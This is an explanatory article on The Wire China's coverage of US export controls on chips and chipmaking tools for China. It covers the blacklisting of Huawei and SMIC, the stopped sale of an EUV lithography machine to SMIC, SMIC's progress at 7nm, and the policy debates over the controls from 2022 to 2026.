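# The Wire China's reporting on US chip export controls against China

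## What is The Wire China, and what are the chip controls it covers?

The Wire China is an online news magazine based in New York that covers China's economy and companies. David Barboza, a former Shanghai bureau chief of The New York Times, founded it, and the first issue appeared in April 2020. By then the US government had already blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, and over the following years it moved to cut China off from the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It uses export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The magazine has reported on these controls for most of its existence.

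### A weekly that reports on China from outside

The Wire China publishes 45 issues a year and charges $25 a month or $249 a year. Each issue has five or six pieces: a cover story of about 3,000 words, a news analysis, an interview, opinion columns, and "The Big Picture", which explains a subject with charts and company data. Cover story writers should ideally interview at least 25 people before they start writing, and the magazine says it generally avoids anonymous sources. That is difficult when covering export controls, because officials and executives often talk only if they won't be named.

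The Wire China has no reporters inside China, so its reporting relies on sources available from abroad, such as company filings, court hearings and interviews with people who have left government or industry. Noah Berman, for instance, has covered the American prosecution of Huawei from the courtroom in Brooklyn. In *A Rare Gem*, a 2023 profile for the magazine of Hong Kong's press club, Scott described the approach as a response to the difficulty of working in China under Xi Jinping, and noted that China's firewall blocks the site. Barboza estimated for Scott that about 60 per cent of subscribers came from the general American market; universities, law firms and multinationals also subscribe.

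Two editors run the magazine: Tom Mitchell, formerly of the Financial Times, and Andrew Peaple, formerly of The Wall Street Journal. Besides Berman, its writers in late 2026 include Savannah Billman, Peiyue Wu and Eliot Chen. Chen, a Toronto-based former researcher at two American think tanks, wrote the magazine's primer on the chip industry, "Semiconductor Shakeup", and a long article on Nvidia, "The AI Lockout".

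Most of the archive is open only to subscribers, so the chip stories that anyone can read in full, including Chen's primer, are a sample of the coverage. The Wire China may well have run a cover story on a subject missing from that sample.

### WireScreen, the sister business

The magazine's owner, The Wire Digital, also owns WireScreen, a database of Chinese companies and the people behind them. Barboza founded WireScreen in 2019 with Lynn Zhang, a former private equity financier. Its staff collect business registrations, shareholder disclosures, procurement notices, patents and court filings, nearly all of them public, and link them so users can trace a company's ownership through several layers of holding firms. Barboza had done the same thing by hand at the Times. His investigation of the hidden wealth of the family of Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, relied largely on corporate records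 and won a Pulitzer Prize in 2013.

In *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting*, an essay for Harvard's Nieman Reports, Barboza gave two reasons for combining a newsroom with a database. First, journalists gather documents, contacts and interview notes every day and throw most of them away once the story is out, although the material could help with the next investigation. Barboza had kept his own, despite the worries of the Times's lawyers. Second, he hoped that selling the data would eventually pay for the reporting, which seems to have happened. By 2023, according to Scott, WireScreen had become the "core of the company" and was helping to pay the bills, and the American arm of the venture capital firm Sequoia had invested.

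In August 2022 the British government blocked the sale of Pulsic, a maker of chip design software, to a Hong Kong holding firm. Chen (2022), in *Semiconductor Shakeup*, used WireScreen and the Hong Kong companies registry to show that UniVista was behind the buyer. UniVista was a two-year-old Shanghai software company with government backing and some money from China's national chip investment fund. A reporter could have found this link without a database like WireScreen, but it would have taken longer.

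The same arrangement creates a conflict of interest, which is most serious for the chip controls. Stricter and more complicated controls are good for WireScreen's business, and The Wire China, which has the same owner, reports on whether the controls are strict enough. WireScreen offers to help companies comply with the controls, using "the same investigative-grade data used by the agencies writing the rules". It lists among its users the US Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls. Its *National Security & Defense* page promotes its own study of how the Chinese military kept buying Nvidia chips after the controls began. WireScreen (2026) announced in April 2026 that the Pentagon had cleared its product for a marketplace from which military buyers can purchase quickly.

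In a conflict of interest statement, The Wire Digital (2024) says that the magazine and WireScreen have separate employees and managers, that WireScreen's staff have no influence over coverage, and that the magazine's journalists do not know who WireScreen's customers are. The last assurance is hard to take literally, because customers' logos are on a public web page. The separation is also incomplete at the top, since Barboza, the magazine's founder, is WireScreen's chief executive. None of this is evidence that anyone has slanted a story, but it does suggest reading the magazine's claims about who owns a company differently from its choice of which loopholes deserve a cover story, because only the ownership claims can be checked against filings.

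### How a chip is made, and what AI needs from it

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries billions of transistors, which are switches that are either on (1) or off (0) and together perform calculations. Chen's primer came out on 11 September 2022, less than a month before BIS issued its most sweeping chip rules. Those rules depend on the terms the primer explains.

A chip is first designed in software. Engineers describe what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) programs turn the description into a layout of transistors and wires and test it for faults. Chen named Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics as the dominant firms in this market and described all three as American-based, though the German company Siemens has owned Mentor since 2017. China's government had made domestic EDA software a priority in its five-year plan, and veterans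 of Cadence and Synopsys had founded or joined Chinese start-ups in the field.

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, don't own factories. They send their finished designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the largest in China is the state-backed SMIC. The foundry coats a silicon disc with a light-sensitive chemical and projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto it, a step called lithography. Other machines then etch away or deposit material where the light has marked the surface, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, while newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, and export restrictions have kept them out of China.

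Foundries sell their manufacturing processes by node, a label in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. A smaller number means a more advanced process. Chen explained the number as the distance between transistors, but added that marketing has made it lose its literal meaning. Neighbouring transistors on a 7 nm chip are more than 50 nm apart, so the label is just the name of a generation. US law still uses these labels to set restrictions. The CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, bars companies that take the money from investing in new Chinese plants for chips at 28 nm or below.

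When Chen wrote, TSMC and Samsung were selling 5 nm chips. Many policymakers had assumed that SMIC lacked the skill and the machines to make 7 nm chips, so the news that it had shipped a batch came as a surprise. Chen reported that some experts thought a foundry limited to DUV machines might never make such chips in quantity at a reasonable cost. Much of the later argument over the controls is about whether those experts were right.

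An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does many simple calculations at once. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, consist mostly of multiplications of large tables of numbers. Most of those multiplications can be done independently, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than one that does them in turn. Training a leading model takes many such chips working together, so the speed at which they exchange data, the interconnect bandwidth, matters as well as the speed of each chip. On this subject Chen relied on the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, whose analysts estimated that training a leading system took up to a month of computing and tens of millions of dollars. They judged that only chips at 12 nm or below were suitable for the most complex networks. With older chips, the same work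 would take orders of magnitude more time, electricity and money. The cost figure is now far too low for a leading model, but the reasoning still applies, and it explains why a government might hope to slow a rival's AI by withholding chips.

Chen also reported a CSET finding that nearly all the AI chips in the Chinese military's purchasing records for March to December 2020 came from American companies, including Nvidia and Intel. The records showed no contracts for Chinese-made AI chips. In every case the military had bought through a Chinese intermediary, so a ban on sales to the military did not stop the purchases.

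### How the controls work

Until 2022, BIS mainly restricted exports to named buyers. Its Entity List is a register of foreign organisations to which nobody may export covered goods without a licence. The weakness of any such list is that it covers only the organisations it names. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which reportedly included some of Huawei's research teams, so the company could buy American technology again.

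A list of buyers also does little to control goods that never pass through the United States. If Huawei's engineers design a phone chip in Shenzhen and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, nothing has left the United States, so an ordinary export control doesn't apply. But the engineers probably used American EDA software, and TSMC's production line certainly includes American machines. The foreign direct product rule extends the licence requirement to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. After BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC needed American permission to deliver that chip. Few foundries can do without American tools, so the rule can apply to chips made almost anywhere.

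In October 2022 BIS went further and controlled the products themselves, for the whole of China, whoever the buyer was. In outline, the sequence runs:

- **May 2019:** BIS puts Huawei on the Entity List.
- **May 2020:** BIS applies the foreign direct product rule to chips that any firm makes for Huawei.
- **December 2020:** BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List.
- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and for the equipment to make advanced chips, going to China.
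- **October 2023:** BIS extends the requirement to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips depend on) and more chipmaking tools, and lists another 140 organisations.
- **January to May 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and the Trump administration abandons it.
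- **April to August 2025:** The Trump administration demands a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, then agrees to grant one in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- **May to July 2025:** BIS demands licences for EDA sales to China and drops the demand after China agrees to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.
- **September to November 2025:** BIS extends the Entity List to companies that listed firms own by half or more, then suspends this "affiliates rule" for a year.
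- **November 2026:** BIS prolongs that suspension and restricts the remote use of AI chips by Chinese companies.

The remote-use rule addresses a gap in the controls on shipments. A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in a data centre in, say, Malaysia, without any chip crossing the Chinese border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Although BIS announced the rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the announcement. The announcement does not cover Nvidia's direct sales to China.

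Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a rule in force since 19 November. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the American rules' measure of chip speed: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a small installation by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. Sales of the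 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, with an exception for American-owned users.

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Congressional Research Service recorded it as rescinded that year. But according to Morrison Foerster, companies spent the eighteen months after the announcement unsure which parts still applied.

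The affiliates rule remains suspended, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets 10 January 2027 as the suspension's new end date. If the rule returns, every exporter of covered goods will have to find out who owns its Chinese customers, through however many holding companies, a service that WireScreen sells.

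## What did it report on Huawei, SMIC and the makers of chipmaking tools?

In *China and the U.S. Entity List*, published seven months after The Wire China's first issue, Barboza (2020) examined how much of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) the blacklist covered. CETC, a state-run conglomerate, had long-standing military ties, 150,000 employees and $28 billion in annual revenue. The US government had been adding CETC units to the Entity List since 2014, fearing that American goods might reach the Chinese military. Barboza used WireScreen, the magazine's sister database, to identify at least 34 CETC institutes and companies on the list. He also found more than 330 CETC affiliates that were not on it, and American firms could legally sell to all of them.

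Washington had apparently listed only the CETC units that worked directly for the military. It had treated the aerospace group AVIC the same way, listing the divisions that build fighter jets but not the airliner business, which has a joint venture with General Electric. Barboza objected that capital and parts can move around inside a group. Some of the listed CETC institutes had also spun off companies, which could apparently buy American goods because Washington had not listed them. William Reinsch, a former Commerce Department official, called enforcement "a cat and mouse game", in which a company can close, change its name and reopen across the street.

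The article says Barboza found no evidence that CETC or its affiliates had tried to get round the controls. They might not need to, since a listed unit could import through a related firm. The figure of 330 therefore shows how many legal routes existed in 2020, but not how much went through them.

Five years later BIS tried a general remedy, the affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS (2025) adds direct and indirect stakes together, so the restrictions apply to a company if one listed institute owns 30 per cent of it and another owns 25 per cent. The Wire China (2025) reported that the rule had added more than 20,000 companies to the list, and described it as central to the sudden deterioration in relations between the US and China that October.

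Even so, the rule would have closed only part of the gap that Barboza found, because it extends restrictions from a listed organisation only to what that organisation owns. It would cover the spin-offs of a listed CETC institute, but a sister company owned only by an unlisted parent could keep buying. The rule was also in force for just six weeks. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025), a law firm's account, the White House announced after trade talks with China that it would suspend the rule for one year from 10 November 2025. When the year ended, BIS extended the suspension by only two months, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treated as part of the truce between the two governments.

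### Huawei, TSMC and SMIC

"Walling Off China", a history of the chip controls that The Wire China published in September 2025, reported that putting Huawei on the Entity List had achieved less than US officials wanted. Noah Berman and Eliot Chen interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials for the article, many of whom spoke anonymously. Their main source on Huawei was Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Allen described "a massive gap" between the pain that the first Trump administration had promised to inflict on Huawei in 2019 and what it achieved. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei, arguing that goods never shipped from the United States were not American exports. In May 2020, according to CSIS, the Commerce Department concluded that the listing had had an effect but had failed to achieve its goals.

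That month BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which closed this loophole by bringing the chips TSMC made for it under American licensing. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes Huawei as one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one to use its first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5 nm process. TSMC's supply to Huawei ended in late 2020. Huawei turned to the American firm Qualcomm for phone processors, but the controls limited it to 4G versions.

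The rule depended on foundries knowing who their customers really were. In October 2024, as Berman and Chen recount, news broke that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, and BIS responded with a new rule that increased scrutiny of foundries. If TSMC did, somebody must have placed the order under another name, much as Reinsch had described in 2020.

Without TSMC, Huawei had to turn to SMIC. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December 2020. The Commerce Department cited China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military bodies of concern. Two days later The Wire China ran a cover story by Brent Crane, "The SMIC Smackdown". The newsletter announcing the story described a terrible week for SMIC. Even before the listing, the index firm MSCI had removed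 the company from its global indices and its co-chief executive had abruptly resigned. Crane presented SMIC as China's best hope for homegrown chips and asked whether it would crack under the pressure.

### The machine that SMIC ordered

In 2018, SMIC ordered an EUV lithography machine, the best chipmaking equipment in the world, from ASML for about $120 million. *The Chip Choke Point* (De Chant, 2021), a cover story published seven weeks after Crane's, reconstructed how American officials stopped the delivery.

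They began lobbying the Dutch government almost immediately. On a visit to The Hague in June 2019, Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, pressed the Dutch to halt the sale. A few weeks later the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited Washington, where the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, showed him an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology. In November 2019 word leaked that the Dutch government had not renewed ASML's export licence. James Lewis of CSIS told De Chant that the Dutch would have approved the sale if Washington had left them alone.

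De Chant also reported a new detail. Several months into the lobbying, the Americans had asked Japan to promise that its firms also would not supply the next generation of lithography machines to any Chinese company, including SMIC. One of those firms, Canon, was developing a competitor to EUV, so a Dutch refusal might have achieved little without a Japanese one. De Chant attributed Pompeo's role and the start of the lobbying to an unnamed former senior official, and no named source in the article confirms the request to Japan. The request is easy to believe, though, because the United States later negotiated openly with both the Netherlands and Japan.

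What makes the machine so hard to copy is mainly its light. The finest DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nm, while EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum. No lens is transparent enough for it either, so mirrors have to steer it. De Chant described the process in roughly these steps:

1. The machine melts tin and drops it into a vacuum chamber as nearly microscopic droplets, while very fast cameras track each one.
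2. A laser pulse flattens the droplet into a pancake, which can absorb more of the next pulse's energy.
3. A second pulse vaporises the tin into a ball of glowing plasma, which emits the 13.5 nm light. The machine does this 50,000 times a second.
4. The light bounces off 11 mirrors on its way to the silicon wafer. One of them carries the pattern of the circuit.

The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, each of which has more than 100 layers of silicon and molybdenum polished to a precision measured in atoms. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, doubted that stealing everything Zeiss knows would solve the problem for spies, because somebody would still have to work out how to make the mirrors. The complete machine has over 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers, many of them the only source in the world for their parts. ASML spent more than 20 years and about 10 billion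 euros bringing it to market.

Losing SMIC's order did not visibly hurt ASML. It shipped 31 EUV machines in 2020 and had a backlog of at least 42 more. China's share of its revenue rose that year from 12 to 18 per cent, because Chinese companies were buying the older DUV machines.

### Making fine patterns with older machines

Those older machines were SMIC's alternative. A single exposure with the best DUV equipment cannot place lines much closer together than about 75 to 80 nm. To fit them closer, a foundry can split one layer's pattern among several masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and expose the layer once with each, so that every new set of lines falls into the gaps left by the last. EUV can often do the same with a single mask.

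Each extra mask adds time and expense, and it has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres. De Chant wrote that a misalignment of one micron could ruin a wafer, which is true but greatly understates the precision required. A micron is 1,000 nm, more than ten times the distance between the lines.

The additional steps also lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If each patterning step spoils 1 per cent of the chips, about 90 per cent still work after ten steps, but only about 60 per cent after fifty. The foundry has paid to process all of them. Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group told De Chant that it was "really hard to get commercial yields" in this way. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School explained that foundries raise their yields through experiments and many small adjustments, and rarely all at once.

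SMIC was about four generations behind the leaders at the time. De Chant wrote that even if it jumped a few of them, it would only reach the point where TSMC had been just before adopting EUV. The analysts he interviewed thought the only sensible course was to abandon advanced nodes for the time being and make simpler chips, which were still in high demand. De Chant concluded that advanced chips were "unlikely to be made in China anytime soon".

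### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The US government was less sure of that and turned to the DUV machines as well, for which it needed the same two allies. Tim Morrison, a former National Security Council official, had told De Chant that the future of export controls lay in small agreements among the few countries that matter rather than in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-nation export control regime. He named the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan as the partners Washington needed.

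The Dutch and the Japanese were reluctant, according to Berman and Chen, and after months of talks the Biden administration issued its October 2022 rules without them. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department, called this a "down payment" to show that America had something at stake too. The talks then sped up. In January 2023 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, received his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, near the White House. He gave them three arrows sewn onto white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about being stronger together. By the end of the month, both countries had agreed to follow the American lead. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told the magazine that Japan could accept the lost sales in China but not a conflict with the United States.

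Even after the agreement, the three governments disagreed about which companies and tools should be off limits, and about whether their nationals could keep servicing machines already in China. The American rules were stricter on all these points. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the largest American toolmakers, complained that the restrictions were stifling their ability to compete with foreign rivals, though they still sold a great deal to China. One person familiar with their lobbying told Berman and Chen that the companies had convinced many officials of the merits of narrow, targeted rules, and that this "may actually have been a mistake".

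In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere in the world. According to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, the extension was partly meant to disrupt the network of domestic suppliers Huawei was building. But BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, whose looser rules had caused the dispute.

The Trump administration next tightened controls on foreign-owned factories in China. On 29 August 2025 it announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to ship equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries, and it applied a similar restriction to TSMC. McGuire (2025), a former official who worked on Biden's chip controls, testified to a House committee that advanced Chinese-owned factories continued to receive essential tools, components and servicing from allied countries. He argued that only countrywide restrictions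 could reliably stop China's progress. McGuire advocates tough controls, but Berman and Chen describe the same disagreement over servicing.

### What SMIC has made since

The advice to leave advanced nodes alone was out of date within about eighteen months. In summer 2022, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found that SMIC had used a 7 nm process for the MinerVa, a chip for mining bitcoin. TechInsights' *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung* calls this a big jump, since the last SMIC process TechInsights had seen was 14 nm. A bitcoin-mining chip is an easy first product because it repeats one small circuit many times.

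A smartphone processor is much harder to make, which is why Huawei's Mate 60 Pro caused such a stir in September 2023. TechInsights found that its processor, the Kirin 9000s, was made with an improved SMIC process called N+2. The Wire China's *What Huawei's New Phone Means for U.S. Efforts to Crimp China* (2023) said that the phone went far beyond what Chinese consumers had expected from a company under sanctions, and that it cast doubt on the controls' effectiveness. A week later, The Wire China's *What Huawei's New Mate 60 Means for China* (2023) called for a more nuanced debate.

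An analysis in the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, attributes the Mate 60 Pro's chip directly to "loose licensing" by the United States, and finds that China had made little headway in replacing American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. Triolo, by contrast, had imagined SMIC getting what it could from the machines it already owned. If the analysis is right, the phone is poor evidence against strict controls, because SMIC had never faced a full blockade.

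TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a further SMIC process, N+3, in the Kirin 9030, the processor of Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max, and found it still well short of the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The STEEL Team and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis then compared the chip with one that TSMC had made on N6, a process in its 7 nm family. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* gives densities of about 113 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC and 108 million for TSMC. SMIC has no EUV, which TSMC uses for several layers of N6. SMIC has therefore gone slightly beyond the point where the 2021 article predicted it would get stuck.

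The STEEL Team also used the teardown to infer how SMIC made the Kirin 9030. The chip's transistors are built on thin upright ridges of silicon, called fins, about 32 nm apart. SMIC appears to start by printing lines 128 nm apart, which a DUV machine can do in one exposure. It coats the sides of each line and removes the line itself, leaving two thinner ones, then repeats the process so that each printed line becomes four. This method avoids some of the alignment problems of separate masks but adds many steps.

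The gap with the leaders has hardly narrowed. TSMC was making 5 nm chips for Huawei in 2020, and SMIC still could not match them five years later. De Chant had put China five to ten years behind. The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the leading Android phones of three years earlier and uses far more power than its current rivals. Huawei's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core draws 1 watt and does 20 per cent more integer calculations. Huawei's designs account for part of that difference, and the manufacturing process for the rest.

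The experts' case in 2021 rested mainly on yield and cost, and the evidence on both is indirect, partly because nobody can tell from a finished chip how many others failed. The STEEL Team judges that N+3 does not match N6 on cost or maturity. But Huawei's sales suggest large-scale production. In Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026), the company says it has shipped more than 100 million of these products since 2023. That figure is Huawei's own, but it is far from what De Chant had pictured, which was SMIC repeating the process until it got "a handful of chips that work". The analysts were probably right that advanced chips would be expensive to make without EUV, but they underestimated how much expense China would accept. Huawei is also looking for gains that don't depend on finer printing. In *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin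 9050 Pro chip*, published in the state-run Global Times, Li and Ma (2026) describe a processor that stacks its logic circuits in layers, and report Huawei's claim that it improves phone performance by 42 per cent.

### China's own lithography machines

De Chant's experts said in 2021 that China had yet to produce an immersion DUV machine, which puts a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print smaller patterns. China has since started making them, according to Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters report of July 2026. It names the manufacturer as Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai. The technology news outlet The Information had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC and its smaller rival Hua Hong among the expected customers. Reuters relied on a single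 unnamed source, who said the machine needs more testing and is still far from matching ASML's. A few machines are also little evidence that they will work in mass production, where they must stay accurate over thousands of wafers.

The technology is also not fully Chinese. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that China's leading DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. De Chant's point about irreplaceable suppliers still holds for the older generation of machines.

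*China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (TrendForce, 2025) summarises a Reuters investigation that found that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine with parts from older ASML machines. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic. According to Tom's Hardware, the prototype was in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen and could generate EUV light but had not yet exposed a wafer.

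In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, presented an EUV light source that it said had 90 per cent Chinese components. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. The source produces 15 watts, while those in ASML's production machines produce 250 or more, so each exposure would take at least 16 times as long. The Korean specialists interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless and should be lifted.

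## How did it explain the making and loosening of the rules?

"Walling Off China" is mainly about the officials who wrote the controls on chips and tools, and what happened to the controls after those officials left government. Berman and Chen's sources had served under Biden or in one of the two Trump administrations. Some spoke anonymously to describe internal deliberations, others because they feared reprisals from the current administration. Nvidia sent a statement, and the State Department defended its reorganisation. The White House, the Commerce Department, BIS and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president, did not respond. The article is therefore stronger on the case for the controls, which their designers make themselves, than on the case for loosening them, which comes mostly from Nvidia and public statements.

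Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia have since covered some of the same material in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials. The study is the best check on the article, but it is not fully independent, because Chivvis and Hsia thank Jake Sullivan and Chris McGuire, who also spoke to The Wire China.

### From the think tanks to the White House

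The October 2022 rule began outside government. At CSET, the think tank whose chip research Chen had used in 2022, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to limit the flow of chips and chipmaking tools to China. McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress whose 750-page report recommended export controls in 2021. McGuire told The Wire China that the group had seen a "chokepoint" in the supply chain, and that Trump's treatment of Huawei had shown that there were legal tools to exploit it. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, along with CSET's director, Jason Matheny.

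Several former officials called Chhabra, who ran the NSC's technology directorate, a key architect of the policy. A former Commerce official said the team used existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go". The Carnegie Endowment study confirms the moves from CSET into government and explains why officials hurried. Chhabra's directorate assumed that AI capabilities grow exponentially with computing power, so a modest early restriction would have large effects later. A cabinet-level committee approved the directorate's strategy paper in the summer of 2021, and a first plan for the controls was ready by the end of that year.

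The administration then took until October 2022 to issue the rules, partly because the Treasury objected. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did, and thought dependence would give the United States leverage in later negotiations over AI. Berman and Chen leave this dispute out, which makes the administration look more united in 2022 than it was.

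The account of Biden's instructions relies on people's memories. Former officials recalled that Biden told them to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls. On competition with China more broadly, four people remembered the order as "go for the jugular". Two people said that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States wouldn't use the foreign direct product rule on Russia if it was planning to use it on China. The United States did use the rule on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine two months later, and the date fits the Carnegie timeline, but the remark is impossible to check.

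Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. On 2 August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the waters around the island and sending almost 200 aircraft into its air defence zone. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, but denied that they were a direct response. An official told Chivvis and Hsia that the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The wording is so similar that this may have been the same person. Biden had approved the controls months before the visit, so it can explain their timing but not the decision to impose them. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor,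 the A100, to China.

The next steps are better documented in public. In a speech on 16 September, Sullivan dropped the aim of staying a couple of generations ahead of China and said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal account published for the American Society of International Law, reproduces the passage, and The Wire China quoted it accurately. The rule followed on 7 October. It also barred Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. Many American engineers and executives there then resigned or changed jobs.

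Berman and Chen quote an unnamed "observer" who called the rule a "genuine landmark". The phrase comes from *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, a CSIS paper by Gregory Allen, whom they quote by name elsewhere. Allen explained there that if Washington had blocked only Nvidia's chips, Chinese customers would have turned to Chinese designers, giving them the sales they needed to catch up. The rule therefore also restricted design software, chipmaking tools and the components of those tools.

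### The quarrel over the limit in 2023

Nvidia soon made two modified chips for China, the A800 and H800, that fell below the limit. Four former officials said the agencies argued for months in 2023 about where to set the next limit. The Commerce Department, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and the three other agencies involved rejected this. The Wire China cites one person for the proposal, and Raimondo did not respond to its request for comment.

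BIS banned both chips that October, so the outcome, at least, is documented. The proposal is also plausible because, according to the Carnegie Endowment study, Raimondo shared much of the Treasury's outlook, and the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments had already taken the other side in the debate over the first rule.

The same person said, though, that Raimondo favoured extending the controls to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. Allen had warned in 2022 about the lack of such controls, which meant a Chinese cloud company could buy more chips than it needed for a data centre in, say, India and smuggle the surplus home. Republicans in Congress still thought Commerce was too soft. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused BIS of too often putting individual companies' commercial interests before national security.

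### Memory chips and the AI diffusion rule

In December 2024 Raimondo said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", and that month her department issued some of its broadest restrictions yet. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains the two main changes, which Berman and Chen cover in one sentence.

The first concerned high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, and with ordinary memory it would sit idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, and Huawei had been buying mostly from Samsung. Because the Korean firms make their memory with American equipment, the foreign direct product rule let BIS stop those sales too.

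The second change applied the same rule to chipmaking tools. A tool built anywhere can now fall under American jurisdiction if it contains a single chip made with American equipment, which in 2024 meant practically every tool in the world. Dutch and Japanese firms are exempt when they ship from their home countries, provided those countries have equivalent controls. South Korean toolmakers got no exemption.

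Sullivan had promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies with a "high fence" around it. *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, treated the December rule as part of a large expansion in the scale and scope of the restrictions. Triolo also argues, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, that the restrictions have spread to much of the chip and advanced computing industry. Some of this growth was planned, since Biden's officials had decided early on to update the limits every year as chips improved. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, told The Wire China that officials had done their best with information that kept changing.

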